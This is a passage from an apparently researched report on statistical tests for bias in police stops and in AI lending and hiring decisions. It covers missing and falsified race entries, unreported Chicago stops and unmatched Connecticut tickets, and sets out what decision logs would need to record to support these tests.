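In the latter case, guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart. Officers can rule out many of them at a glance, so they search fewer, and those they do search are more often guilty. This could easily happen on a real road. Simoiu and colleagues suggest, for instance, that innocent members of a minority who expect unfair treatment may act nervously, which makes them harder to tell from the guilty.

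### Estimating the threshold

Simoiu and colleagues responded with the threshold test, which tries to estimate the threshold t itself. For each race in each police department, their model has three unknowns: the average chance that a stopped driver is carrying contraband, how much that chance varies from driver to driver, and t. The records contain only the search rate and the hit rate, so many combinations of the three unknowns can fit them, as the example of the red and blue drivers shows.

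The model avoids this problem by pooling information across departments. It treats each group's average risk as a combination of a race effect, which is the same in every department, and a department effect, which is the same for every race. It treats the variation in risk the same way. With 100 departments and three racial groups, this cuts the unknowns from 900 to 504, which is fewer than the 600 numbers available from the records.

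When Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops in North Carolina, they found that infra-marginality had probably made the ordinary outcome test misleading. The 2020 national study used a faster version and estimated that state patrol officers searched white drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 20.9%, compared with 16.0% for Black drivers and 13.9% for Hispanic drivers. In the cities, the thresholds were 10.0%, 5.0% and 4.6%. These thresholds are much clearer evidence of bias against Black drivers than the hit rates were. The study attributes the difference to a small number of Black drivers who were very likely to be carrying contraband, because searches of them raised the average hit rate.

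These estimates depend on the model's assumptions. If the gap in risk between groups differs from one department to the next in ways the model does not allow for, the estimated thresholds may be wrong. The model also assumes one threshold per race within each area, so a department with stricter search policies in some neighbourhoods could appear biased when it isn't. But the Stanford team found that their main results held under fairly large changes to the model's starting assumptions.

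Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found another weakness when they fitted the model separately to daytime and night-time stops of pedestrians in New York. The model estimated very different risks for the same group before and after dark, although the day-night comparison makes sense only if risk stays about the same. Their own version forces the risks to match and the thresholds to be no higher at night. It caught more of the biased precincts in simulations, but this is not very surprising because they generated the simulated data according to those same two rules.

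*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that the threshold test also takes considerable statistical knowledge to understand and carry out. This matters for a disclosure law because a police chief or judge is unlikely to act on a result that only a specialist can check.

### Combining the two simple tests

Gaebler and Goel (2025) offer a much easier test in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*. It indicates bias against a group only if officers search its members more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

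They prove that the test is correct under one main condition. Among stopped drivers with the same chance of carrying contraband, the share who are Black must either rise throughout or fall throughout as that chance increases. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property.

The proof assumes that officers do not have a lower threshold for Black drivers. If Black drivers are the lower-risk group, fewer of them will reach the threshold, so officers will not search them more often. If they are the higher-risk group, those who reach it will be at least as likely to have contraband, so their hit rate will not be lower. Neither case produces both a higher search rate and a lower hit rate, so when an analyst sees both, the threshold for Black drivers must be lower.

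The example of drivers with 5%, 50% and 75% chances of carrying contraband violates the condition, because everyone at 50% is Black and everyone at 75% is white. If 20% of Black drivers and 10% of white drivers belonged to the riskier type, officers who applied the same search threshold to both groups would search Black drivers twice as often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. The new test would wrongly report bias in this textbook case, so using it means assuming that real data seldom look like this.

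The assumption seems reasonable. Gaebler and Goel estimated risks from data on loans, bail, police searches and law students' bar exams, and the condition held approximately in all four. When they simulated biased and unbiased decisions with these data, the test was nearly always correct when it produced a result. The ordinary outcome test often indicated bias against the group that the simulated decision-makers had favoured.

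They applied their test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies were biased against Black people in their searches and 32 against Hispanic people. Almost all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have implied that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people, which is hard to believe given the rest of the research. Gaebler and Goel could not check their condition on these data, because California officers record many details only when they carry out a search.

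The test also doesn't measure how large the bias is, and it often misses moderate bias when the groups' underlying risks are far apart, so an inconclusive result doesn't rule out bias. But the test needs only totals for each group, so almost any agency that records searches and contraband could run it.

### What changes when software decides

An automated system removes one of the obstacles to outcome tests. Nobody can observe an officer's threshold directly, so Simoiu and colleagues had to estimate it. A lending program can save each applicant's score and the cut-off, so an analyst can leave out the safest borrowers and compare those who barely qualified for a loan.

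Suppose the cut-off is 60, and among borrowers who scored from 60 to 64, 92% of women and 85% of men repay. The cut-off is the same for everyone, but the score apparently underestimates women's chances of repaying, so a woman has to be a safer borrower than a man to get a loan. Gaebler and Goel count this as discrimination even if nobody intended it, because their definition compares the lender's decisions with applicants' actual chances of repaying, not with the lender's mistaken estimates.

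Outcomes are much harder to get for AI decisions than for traffic searches. An officer knows within minutes whether a search found anything, and records the result on the same form as the stop. A lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower repaid. An employer needs months to judge a new worker, and the company that built the hiring program may never learn the result. Someone has to send the outcome back and attach it to the right decision record, which requires an identifier that both organisations keep. The EU's six-month minimum retention period would allow a company to delete the record of a two-year loan before the last payment.

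Many outcomes are also worse measures than contraband. If an employer measures performance by supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors underrate women, the women the program selected will appear to perform worse than the men. The outcome test will then suggest that the program favoured women. Loan repayment has a similar flaw if the lender charges one group more interest. The higher interest makes the loans harder to repay, which can hide that the lender chose safer borrowers from that group.

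*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which adapts Gaebler and Goel's test to the review of academic papers, deals with weak measures by using five of them, all based on what happened to the papers later. It does not equate any of the five with quality. An employer could likewise use ratings, attendance and length of employment, though a bias that affected all three would remain.

### People who never get an outcome

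When a lender or employer rejects an applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan or done the job. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines who has a recorded outcome, or "label." Policing has the same problem, since nobody knows what was in the cars that officers didn't search. However, police records contain outcomes for the people who received the harsh treatment, while a lender's records contain them only for the people who received the loan.

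The outcome test still works, because it uses only the people who were accepted. Gaebler and Goel's test also works, with approval and repayment rates in place of search and hit rates. But nobody can calculate how many rejected applicants would have repaid, or whether the score is accurate below the cut-off, which are the questions a rejected applicant would most want answered. If a program rejects every member of a group, neither test can be run, even if the discrimination is blatant, because the group has no outcomes.

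The most reliable remedy is to approve some rejected applicants at random. Suppose a lender turns down 4,000 people and then lends $5,000 each to a random 200 of them. If 30% default at a loss of $3,000 each, and the others pay $600 each in interest, the lender loses $96,000. If half the sample are women, the gap between men's and women's repayment rates would have to exceed about 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a smaller gap would require a larger sample and cost more. Borrowers who default are also left with debt and damaged credit, and random approval is unacceptable where a mistake could injure someone.

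A cheaper approach uses differences in strictness that already exist. If courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, for example, researchers can learn about borderline defendants by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Gaebler and Goel regard this kind of method as convincing but usable only in certain settings. A program with a single cut-off doesn't vary in strictness, but two lenders may use the same program with different cut-offs, or one lender may lower its cut-off from 60 to 55. The lower cut-off produces outcomes for people who scored between 55 and 59, at no cost beyond the loans the lender chose to make, but not for someone who scored 30.

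Analysts could also use credit records, which may show whether applicants rejected by one lender repaid loans from another. The first lender wouldn't have to make any bad loans, but companies would have to share sensitive data about people who are not their customers. Applicants who found another lender were probably safer than those who didn't, so the results would overstate how likely rejected applicants are to repay.

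Finally, analysts can estimate the missing outcomes from accepted applicants with similar details. This adds almost no expense. It is also somewhat safer for software than for police, because a program's log can contain everything the program used, while an officer may have acted on a smell or gesture that nobody wrote down. But nobody with a score of 30 was accepted, so the estimate for such people is an extrapolation that can't be checked against any record.

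In lending, Gaebler and Goel's test can also fail when one group is easier to judge than another. In an example from their 2024 preprint, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The test indicates bias against the second group, although the bank applied the same standard to both. A lender with detailed credit histories for one group and thin ones for another could produce this pattern. But its histories might be thin because it chose to ignore information that would have helped good applicants, as banks once did to justify refusing loans to racial minorities.

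### A worked decision record

Omar, a hypothetical applicant, asks for a $5,000 loan over 24 months. The lender's program scores him 57, just below the cut-off, but the lender approves him as part of its random sample. The table shows a record that would support the tests above.

| Field | Omar's entry | Counterpart in a stop record | Who can fill it in | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
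| Case number and date | 20417; March 4, 2024 | Date and time of stop | Lender's software | Attaching the outcome to the right decision |
| Lender and product | Lender A; $5,000 over 24 months | Police agency and place | Lender's software | The threshold test, which compares several agencies or lenders |
| Program version | 4.2 | Officer's badge number | Provider | Tracing a disparity to one version; replay |
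| Information used | Income, debts, payment history | Reason for the stop, in part | Lender's software | Replay; estimating outcomes for rejected people |
| Score | 57 | None | Provider's program | Comparing people near the cut-off |
| Cut-off | 60 | None; analysts must estimate it | Lender | Comparing people near the cut-off |
| Random approval | Yes | None | Lender | Learning how rejected people would have done |
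| Human action | None | None | Lender | Separating the program's effect from the staff's |
| Decision | Approved | Whether there was a search | Lender | Approval rates, and so Gaebler and Goel's test |
| Race and sex | Omar's own answers, stored separately | Officer's perception | Applicant | Every comparison between groups |
| Outcome | Repaid in full | Whether the search found contraband | Lender, or whoever bought the loan | The outcome test, the threshold test and Gaebler and Goel's test |
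| Outcome rule and date | No payment over 90 days late; March 2026 | Type of search and of contraband | Lender | Comparing lenders; excluding loans that are still running |

If Omar had been an ordinary rejected applicant, his outcome entry should read "none: rejected". If it were blank, an analyst could not distinguish him from a borrower whose loan is still outstanding, or from one whose lender failed to report a default.

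The software can fill in most of the record when it makes a decision, but it can't fill in the outcome, which has not happened yet, and it may lack the applicant's race and sex, which the lender may not know or may not be allowed to ask. Every test in this section needs both the demographic data and the outcome. A logging law that covers only what the software can record by itself would produce detailed records that cannot be used for any of these tests.

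The random-approval entry is also easy to overlook. Without it, the lender seems to have approved Omar by mistake or as a favour, and his repayment would count in the ordinary figures for his group. An analyst studying how the program treats people should exclude random approvals from those figures and use them only to estimate outcomes below the cut-off.

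## Missing and guessed entries, race above all

Comparing how officers treat different racial groups requires each driver's race, which is often missing. In the Stanford archive, race is missing for 99.9% of stops in the Seattle file and 96% in the New Jersey state patrol file. When officers did record race, many guessed from the driver's appearance, and some entered a race they probably knew was wrong. Companies would have all these problems with their records of AI decisions, and many would start with no race data.

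### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians sort missing data by what makes an entry likely to be blank. Suppose officers search 100 Black drivers and 100 white drivers and find contraband 30 times in each group, so both hit rates are 30%.

Data are missing completely at random if every record has the same chance of a blank. An example is a computer fault that wipes the race from every fifth record. The analyst has less data, but both hit rates stay at about 30%.

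Data are "missing at random" if the chance of a blank depends only on what the record shows. For example, officers on the night shift might skip the race field half the time, whoever the driver is. Dropping the incomplete records would give daytime searches too much weight, but the analyst can correct this by counting each complete night-time record twice.

Data are missing not at random if the chance of a blank depends on the value that should have been there. Suppose officers leave race blank for 40 of the 70 failed searches of Black drivers and record it for every other search. The hit rate for Black drivers then rises from 30% (30 out of 100) to 50% (30 out of 60), and officers seem to be biased against white drivers.

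Ordinary corrections don't fix this. An analyst might fill in the 40 blanks by looking at similar records. Among failed searches with a recorded race, 30% were of Black drivers, so she would assign 12 of the blanks to Black drivers and 28 to white drivers. That gives hit rates of 42% for Black drivers and 23% for white drivers, when the true rate is 30% for both. To do better, she would have to know how often officers left out the race of Black drivers, and she can't learn that from the file.

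### What the blanks look like

Kher and Hardin looked for patterns in the missing entries of 88 Stanford datasets, using up to 20 common fields in each. For each week of stops, they calculated the share of blank entries in each field and averaged those shares. In their example, five Chicago stops have every time recorded but lack one race and two ages. The blank shares are 0%, 20% and 40%, which average 20%.

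If entries were missing completely at random, this average would stay roughly level from week to week, but it often didn't. In some files it jumped to a new level, which could mean that the agency had changed its form, and in others it rose and fell or became more erratic. Blanks also peaked in the early morning in Chicago, New Jersey, Ohio and Wisconsin, though the hourly differences were small.

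These patterns are good evidence that the entries are not missing completely at random. They are weaker evidence that the data are missing not at random, the kind of gap analysts cannot correct for, because the records include the date and hour and an analyst can adjust for them. Kher and Hardin acknowledge that their method cannot test directly for data missing not at random. They argue for it largely from motive, since officers write the records that others use to judge them.

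Information from outside the race field can strengthen that case. A study of Boston stops in 2001, *Are police-reported driving while Black data a valid indicator of the race*, linked missing race entries to the racial make-up and poverty level of the driver's home area, and to whether the stop ended in a ticket. It concluded that the police data understated how often officers stopped drivers of colour.

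Counting blank fields also misses default values that look like real entries. Baumgartner, Epp and Shoub (2018) found in *Suspect Citizens* that 49% of 20 million stops in North Carolina were recorded as happening at exactly midnight, as were 99.9% of the State Highway Patrol's stops. Midnight was evidently the default when nobody entered a time. Taking those times literally would have ruined any comparison of stops in daylight and darkness. Software logs are prone to the same fault because programmers often give a field a default value such as zero, which may also be a real score.

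### Belmont County, Ohio

When analysts can't correct for missing entries, they can still work out how much those entries could affect the results. Kher and Hardin did this for the outcome test, which treats a lower hit rate for Black drivers as a sign of bias against them. The figures for Belmont County illustrate the calculation.

| Recorded race | Searches | Contraband found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
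| Black | 215 | 45 | 20.9% |
| White | 2,012 | 286 | 14.2% |
| None | 647 | 4 | 0.6% |

If the analyst ignores the blanks, the hit rate for Black drivers is 0.067 higher than for white drivers, which suggests bias against white drivers. But the 647 drivers without a recorded race could have belonged to either group. (Some may have belonged to neither, a possibility the calculation leaves out.) There are 3,220 ways to divide the four successful and 643 failed searches between the two groups. These are the extremes:

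| Who the unrecorded drivers were | Black hit rate | White hit rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black | 49/862 | 286/2,012 | −0.085 |
| Failed searches Black, successful ones white | 45/858 | 290/2,016 | −0.091 |
| All white | 45/215 | 290/2,659 | +0.100 |
| Failed searches white, successful ones Black | 49/219 | 286/2,655 | +0.116 |

The gap could therefore be anywhere from about −0.09 to +0.12, and the records alone cannot settle even which group the test favours.

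The extremes are not equally believable. The gap would turn negative only if at least 27% of the 643 failed searches were of Black drivers, and the share was 9% among failed searches with a recorded race. If the drivers whose race wasn't recorded had the same racial mix as the others, the gap would shrink only slightly, to about +0.05. Kher and Hardin plot every possible division with equal weight, which puts the middle of the plot where about half the unrecorded drivers are Black. The plots show only what is possible, so Kher and Hardin go too far when they take the ones for Ohio as a sign of more discrimination against Black drivers than anyone had understood.

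Officers in Belmont County found contraband in only four of the searches for which they recorded no race. They would have found it about 96 times if those searches had succeeded as often as the others. Officers may have tended to leave the race blank after finding nothing, or the records may have come from a different kind of search. Either way, dropping these records is hard to defend.

In Ohio, 87 counties had missing race entries. When the blanks were ignored, 77 appeared biased against white drivers and 10 against Black drivers. Accounting for the blanks could reverse the direction of the apparent bias in 71 counties, including 66 that had appeared biased against white drivers. Results from the other four states that Kher and Hardin tested were much more robust to missing entries.

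| State file | Stops with no race | Counties with missing entries | Counties that could change sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 8.7% | 87 | 71 |
| Colorado | 12.9% | 32 | 2 |
| Wisconsin | 14.5% | 49 | 5 |
| Washington | 28.2% | 31 | 6 |
| Maryland | 0.4% | 60 (police agencies) | 2 |

Washington had more than three times Ohio's share of missing entries but far fewer doubtful counties, so the overall share of blanks is a poor guide to how reliable a result is. Blanks matter here when they are on search records, and a state could have few blanks overall but many on those records. A regulator who set a single limit for missing data, such as 5% of all entries, would miss this problem.

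Kher and Hardin could not run the calculation for New Jersey, California or Chicago. They explain that when race was missing from these files, the search and contraband entries were missing too, so there was no search result to assign to either group. Their own list of missing entries doesn't quite fit this explanation, since it shows no missing races in California and no missing search entries in Chicago, where 31% of races are blank. But the problem they describe is real. If a log loses the whole row when one field fails, an analyst can't estimate even the possible range.

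Most researchers drop incomplete records. Chanin and Welsh (2020), in *Examining the Validity of Traffic Stop Data*, reviewed more than 100 papers and reports on traffic stops and found that only 19 meaningfully discussed data quality. In San Diego, 19% of stop records from 2014 and 2015 had a missing or incorrect entry.

In Cincinnati, the share of faulty stop records fell from 30% to 0.5% over five years, after researchers drew attention to the stop location, which officers had often failed to enter properly. A program could improve its records even faster if it didn't let people save incomplete ones. But if it requires an answer that nobody has, people will enter something to get past the screen. A better form would have separate codes for "not asked", "declined to answer" and "lost", so that analysts could tell these cases apart.

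### Recording the race an officer sees

A completed race field is often a guess. California law requires officers to record the race they perceive and bars them from asking the driver. Kher and Hardin quote bills from New York and Tennessee with similar wording. The Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board's *2027 Annual RIPA Report Stop Data Section Draft* (2026) explains that California uses perceived race because profiling depends partly on what the officer perceives. An officer who searches a man because he looks Hispanic has profiled him, even if the man calls himself white.

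Gera and Pierson (2024), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, turned this into a test. They followed drivers whom state patrols in Arizona, Colorado and Texas had stopped more than once. For 9% of these drivers, officers recorded different races at different stops. Most of them, 54,170 people, had been recorded as both white and Hispanic. The test compares each driver with himself:

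searched = driver's usual rate + other factors × their effects + δ × (1 if recorded as Hispanic, 0 if white) + chance

The same driver was an estimated 0.4 percentage points more likely to be searched when an officer recorded them as Hispanic, a large difference given that officers search only 1.7% of these drivers. The result was similar after accounting for the place, time and officer.

The test's weak point is that an officer might search a driver first and only then decide that he looks Hispanic. Gera and Pierson think this is less likely, because people judge race very quickly, and they add that it would also be a troubling bias. The test would be impossible with self-reported race, because a driver would usually report the same race at every stop.

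Officers identify the race of some groups much more reliably than others. *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith, 2024) compared criminal justice records with Census Bureau data, which mostly come from people's own answers or their families'. The two disagreed for 17% of criminal defendants, whose race usually comes from a police report, but for only 10% of prisoners, whom prisons are more likely to ask about their race. Both kinds of criminal justice record were usually right about Black and white people but often wrong about Hispanic people, Asians, Pacific Islanders and Native Americans.

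These errors can hide a disparity. *Effect of racial misclassification in police data on estimates of racial disparities* (2023) found that the most common mistake was recording Hispanic people as white, which could lead analysts to conclude wrongly that police ticketed the two groups at the same rate. Officers are also poor at recognising mixed ancestry. In 2025 they marked only 1.1% of the people they stopped in California as multiracial, about 82% below the share expected from the state's population. The stop figure comes from officers' guesses and the population figure from residents' own answers, so the gap is weak evidence about whom officers stop.

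PORAC, a California police organisation, also objects that the state's form records what the officer perceived after the stop began, whereas bias in choosing whom to stop depends on what the officer could see beforehand. An officer following a car at night may learn the driver's race only at the window. This is a fair criticism of using the race field to study stops, but it hardly applies to studying searches, which usually come after the officer has met the driver.

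### Wrong entries in Texas

An officer who wants to look fair can leave the race blank or record the wrong one. In 2015 KXAN, a television station, found that Texas state troopers were recording many minority drivers, most of them Hispanic, as white. Poynter (2016) reported that four of the five most common names among ticketed drivers listed as white sounded Hispanic. At a legislative hearing, state police officials blamed a computer fault. In *Finding Errors in Texas Data* (Collister), the station's reporter recalls that their director eventually told the station it had been right and the agency had been wrong.

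Many of these entries may have been honest mistakes, or reflected the view that Hispanic people can also be white. Luh (2022), in *Not so black and white*, looked for deliberate ones by comparing failed searches with successful ones. Honest mistakes should be about equally likely in both. A trooper who wants to hide bias gains only by relabelling failed searches, and runs less risk with them, because a successful search may end up before a judge who can see that the entry is wrong.

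Suppose the trooper searches 100 Hispanic drivers and finds contraband on 34, and searches 100 white drivers and finds it on 40. He then records 15 of the failed Hispanic searches as white. The Hispanic hit rate rises to 34 out of 85, or 40%, and the white rate falls to 40 out of 115, or 35%, so the data now seem to show bias against white drivers instead of Hispanic drivers.

Luh studied searches from 2010 to 2015 and used drivers' surnames and addresses to estimate which of them were Hispanic. Troopers had recorded a different race for about 26% of those drivers. The mismatch was 2.3 percentage points more common after failed searches than after successful ones. This difference was small on average but concentrated among certain troopers, and Luh estimates that the misreporting noticeably inflated their hit rates for Hispanic drivers.

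At least some of the difference may be innocent. A successful search often leads to an arrest, which gives the trooper more time with the driver and his documents, so the race entry may be more accurate. The figures for individual troopers are very uncertain because most of them searched few Hispanic drivers, and the typical margin of error was larger than the differences between troopers. The study is reasonable evidence of deliberate misreporting in the force as a whole, but it would be a poor basis for disciplining any individual trooper.

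Florida may have had a similar episode. *Crisis Control through Administrative Records* matched 735,166 stops there with voter records, on which people give their own race. Officers usually recorded Black drivers' race correctly, but from early 2012 until 2014 they listed an unusually high number as white. The change followed the February 2012 killing in Florida of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, which drew national attention to racial profiling.

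Wrong entries are more dangerous than blank ones. An analyst can see a blank and calculate how much it might matter, as in Belmont County, but a false entry looks like any other. PPIC's *Racial Disparities in Law Enforcement Stops* notes that the recorded race can't be checked in California's data. The Texas and Florida studies could check it only because they had drivers' identities. Removing names from a log protects people's privacy but makes falsified entries harder to detect, so an auditor should be able to see the names for at least a sample of records.

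Texas responded by requiring troopers to ask drivers their race, which California forbids. Asking makes false entries harder to excuse, but the entry then records the driver's answer rather than what the trooper perceived.

### Where a company could get race data

A hiring program that never receives applicants' race can still treat racial groups differently, because names, addresses and schools are correlated with race. To test for this, someone has to add each applicant's race to the data by asking applicants, estimating it from other details, or having people judge it from photographs.

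Asking applicants is usually the most accurate method. It is also the most open, since they know what they have disclosed and can refuse. But refusals bring back the problem of Belmont County. People who expect discrimination may be less willing to answer, and if they are also treated differently, the remaining answers will be misleading. A company should ask before it decides, because a rejected applicant has little reason to fill in another form. The stored answers are sensitive, and they could leak or a manager could misuse them. Keeping them separate from the applications reduces the risk of misuse.

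Estimating race requires no cooperation from applicants. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures for surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black. Her neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's white residents and three in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the surname percentages by these neighbourhood rates (per 10,000) gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black. Her estimated chance of being Black is therefore 1.2 / (0.6 + 1.2), or 67%. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

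An estimate of 67% is useful for calculating totals across thousands of applicants, but it is too uncertain to treat as a fact about any one of them. Some analysts use a cut-off instead, which creates a different error. Luh changed a driver's recorded race to Black only if more than 90% of residents in the driver's postal area were Black. Few areas in Texas qualify, and Black people who live in them may differ in income from those who live elsewhere. A similar cut-off could make a lender's measured gap in approvals too large or too small. If the lender's program uses the applicant's address, analysts may also confuse the effect of race with that of neighbourhood.

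Estimating people's race intrudes on their privacy in a less visible way. The company needs only details it already has, but it assigns people a race without asking them and often without telling them.

Airbnb, the home-rental company, has an outside contractor look at users' names and profile photographs and record the race it perceives. Airbnb began the project in 2020 with the civil-rights group Color Of Change. It removes account details and makes the booking data less precise so that the labels are hard to trace to individuals. It reported that in 2021, guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of their attempts to book, compared with 91.4% for guests perceived as Black.

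Perceived race is a suitable measure for Airbnb, as it is for the police, because a host who discriminates acts on a name and a face. It is much less suitable for a hiring program that receives no photographs. The raters' errors probably resemble those of police officers, who disagreed about many drivers they had met in person. A profile picture also may not show a person. The method exposes users' faces to strangers. Airbnb lets users opt out, which is fairer to them but could result in missing entries that are not random.

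### What the law allows

American law on recording race varies by industry. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race. The main exception is mortgages, where lenders must ask. If someone applying in person declines to answer, the loan officer must record a race based on the applicant's appearance or surname, much as a California police officer would. Under certain conditions, lenders may also ask in order to test themselves for discrimination. The regulation doesn't stop them from estimating race for this purpose, and federal regulators have themselves estimated it from surnames and addresses to look for bias in car loans.

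Federal employment law does not forbid employers to ask applicants about race, but employers may not use the answers to decide whom to hire. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, and its guidance does not allow those audits to use estimated race. Companies there need race data reported by applicants themselves or by people who took part in a test.

European law is stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits companies from processing data on ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. An estimate of someone's ethnicity probably counts as such data. The AI Act's exception for detecting bias would not easily cover an arrangement like Airbnb's, because companies that rely on the exception may not pass the data to others. Replacing the human raters with face-analysis software would be legally riskier, because the Act bans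 most systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data.

A logging law that required race data would therefore have to change some of these rules or work around them. An independent body could ask applicants their race and store the answers under a case number, while the company stored its decision records under the same number. The body would join the two files only to run the tests. Each race entry should also include its source, whether the applicant, a formula or a rater. A man named Mendez who considers himself white might be recorded as white by his own answer, as Hispanic by a formula that uses surnames, and as either by a rater. An analyst who combined these entries without knowing their sources could find a disparity caused entirely by the labels.

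## Stops that were never reported and tickets that cannot be found

A blank field is easier to deal with than a missing record. An analyst of the Belmont County data could see 647 searches with no race recorded and work out how much they might matter. When an officer never reports a stop, the file contains nothing to count. Chicago police have left hundreds of thousands of stops out of their data reports to the state. Connecticut's State Police, by contrast, reported thousands of tickets that auditors could not find in court records.

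### Chicago's two sets of records

A Chicago officer who pulls a driver over should create two records. The officer radios the city's dispatch centre, which logs the stop, and then fills in the state's form, which was a paper "blue card" until early 2026. The police department sends the data from the forms to the state. A separate city agency, the Office of Emergency Management and Communications, keeps the dispatch log, which is not used in the state's count.

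*Chicago Police Made Nearly 200,000 Secret Traffic Stops Last Year* (Sabino, 2024), an investigation for the non-profit newsrooms Bolts and Injustice Watch, compared the log with the forms. It found nearly 200,000 stops that dispatchers had logged in 2023 but the police had not properly reported. WTTW News later made the same comparison in *211K Traffic Stops Were Not Documented by Chicago Police Officers in 2024* (2025) and *CPD Failed to Document 267K Traffic Stops in 2025* (2026). The table combines these figures with the reported total for 2023 from the Chicago radio station WBEZ.

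| Year | Stops recorded on the state's form | Stops only in the dispatch log | Share with no form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 535,088 | Nearly 200,000 | About 27% |
| 2024 | 295,846 | 210,622 | 42% |
| 2025 | 224,846 | 267,240 | 54% |

Larry Snelling, who ran the department from 2023 to July 2026, had promised to reduce traffic stops, and the official figures seemed to show a fall of 58% in two years. Including unreported stops, the fall was about a third. From 2024 to 2025, recorded stops fell by 24%, but the total fell by only 3%. About four-fifths of the recorded decline that year came from more stops going unreported.

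In June 2025 a police official, Noe Flores, gave the city council a partial explanation, quoted in WTTW News' *CPD Working to ‘Fix’ Problem That Led to 211K Undocumented Traffic Stops* (2025). The dispatch log may show an officer on a traffic stop when the officer is really at a crash, on a seat-belt operation, or with a car pulled over because of a crime. A crash reasonably explains a missing form, but the other two examples are weaker because department policy requires a form every time an officer stops a driver, whatever the reason. Flores was sure that mislabelling did not account for the whole gap.

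Two former commanders suggested to Sabino that dispatchers sometimes logged pedestrian stops as traffic stops, and that some paper cards were lost or not yet entered. They thought these errors explained only a small part of the discrepancy, and later events support that view. The department replaced the cards with an electronic system in February 2026, which should have narrowed the gap sharply if lost paper had been the main cause, but Injustice Watch found no sustained reduction. In July 2026, *Chicago Police Promised to 'Fix' Secret Traffic Stops* (Sabino, 2026) reported that more than half of stops were still missing from the official data.

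The police had known their figures were too low. Commanders circulated weekly activity reports that used the dispatch log alongside the forms. Yet when the city's Inspector General studied the use of force, the department supplied data only on stops that had forms, and it could not estimate how many stops officers had failed to report.

### What the missing stops could hide

The dispatch log shows that a stop took place, so analysts can count the missing stops. They can't study those stops further because the log doesn't record the driver's race or whether officers searched the car.

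They can still calculate how much the missing stops might matter, as in Belmont County. Advocacy groups reported that 44% of the drivers stopped in Chicago in 2024 were Black, a figure that must come from the forms, since the log doesn't record race. The true share was 26% if none of the 210,622 unreported drivers was Black, and 67% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but a moderate difference could raise the share above half. If 60% of the unreported drivers were Black, the true share was 51%.

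In 2021, a plainclothes officer pulled over Jacquez Beasley and his brother for a plate violation. More officers arrived, handcuffed his brother and searched the car. They found nothing and wrote no ticket. The stop does not appear in the state's data, according to a lawsuit that Beasley and four other drivers filed against the city in 2023. Beasley believes the officers would have reported the stop if they had found something.

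If many officers behave this way, the hit rates in Chicago's official data are too high, especially for the group that officers most often search without finding anything. But an earlier investigation by Block Club Chicago and Injustice Watch found that when officers made a gun arrest, they often didn't report that it had begun with a traffic stop. That would make the hit rates too low. Researchers can't correct the rates because nobody knows which omission is more common.

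### Agencies that send nothing

The Illinois Department of Transportation's *Illinois Traffic and Pedestrian Stop Study* page describes the state's system as a "self-reporting application". Police agencies type in their stops one at a time or upload a text file, and the state publishes what it receives.

Some agencies send no data or only part of it. Illinois had 997 active police agencies at the end of 2023. WBEZ reported that 158 of them had submitted nothing for that year and another 23 had submitted only part of their data. Together they made up 18% of the total, down from 21% the year before. Most of those that sent nothing were small departments far from Chicago, but one was North Chicago, which had also failed to report in 2021 and 2022.

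These failures are serious, because the law has required the data since 2004. But they are much easier to notice than Chicago's, since the state has a list of its police agencies and can see which ones have not filed. Chicago filed hundreds of thousands of rows each year, and its data looked complete.

WGLT (2023), another Illinois radio station, reported that the state board that monitors the data once went seven years without meeting. Amy Thompson, a lawyer who sat on the board, told Sabino that the board could only advise and had no power to make the police report accurately.

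### Connecticut's unmatched tickets

Connecticut's State Police report their stops to a racial-profiling database. When a trooper writes a ticket for an infraction (a minor offence such as speeding), the court system normally receives a record too, so each infraction ticket in the database should have a match in the court records.

The Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project, which runs the database, checked this in an audit published in 2023, after news reports that four troopers had invented tickets. The auditors could not match 25,966, or 3.2%, of 804,063 infraction records that the State Police had reported from 2014 to 2021. Ken Barone, who led the audit, said these records "had a high likelihood of being false or inaccurate" (Connecticut Public, *Auditor says latest report 'confirmed our findings'*, 2024).

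The unmatched records listed drivers as white more often, and as Black or Hispanic less often, than the matched records did. Including them overstated the white share of drivers ticketed by the State Police. An error of 3.2% would hardly change a statewide average, but it could greatly change the figures for one trooper. If a trooper writes 100 real tickets, 20 of them to Black drivers, and then invents 50 tickets to white drivers, the Black share of the trooper's tickets drops from 20% to 13%.

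The racial pattern does not prove dishonesty, though. Some genuine tickets never reach the court database that the auditors used. If troopers wrote most of those tickets in small, mostly white towns, the unmatched records would include an unusually high share of white drivers even if every trooper had been honest.

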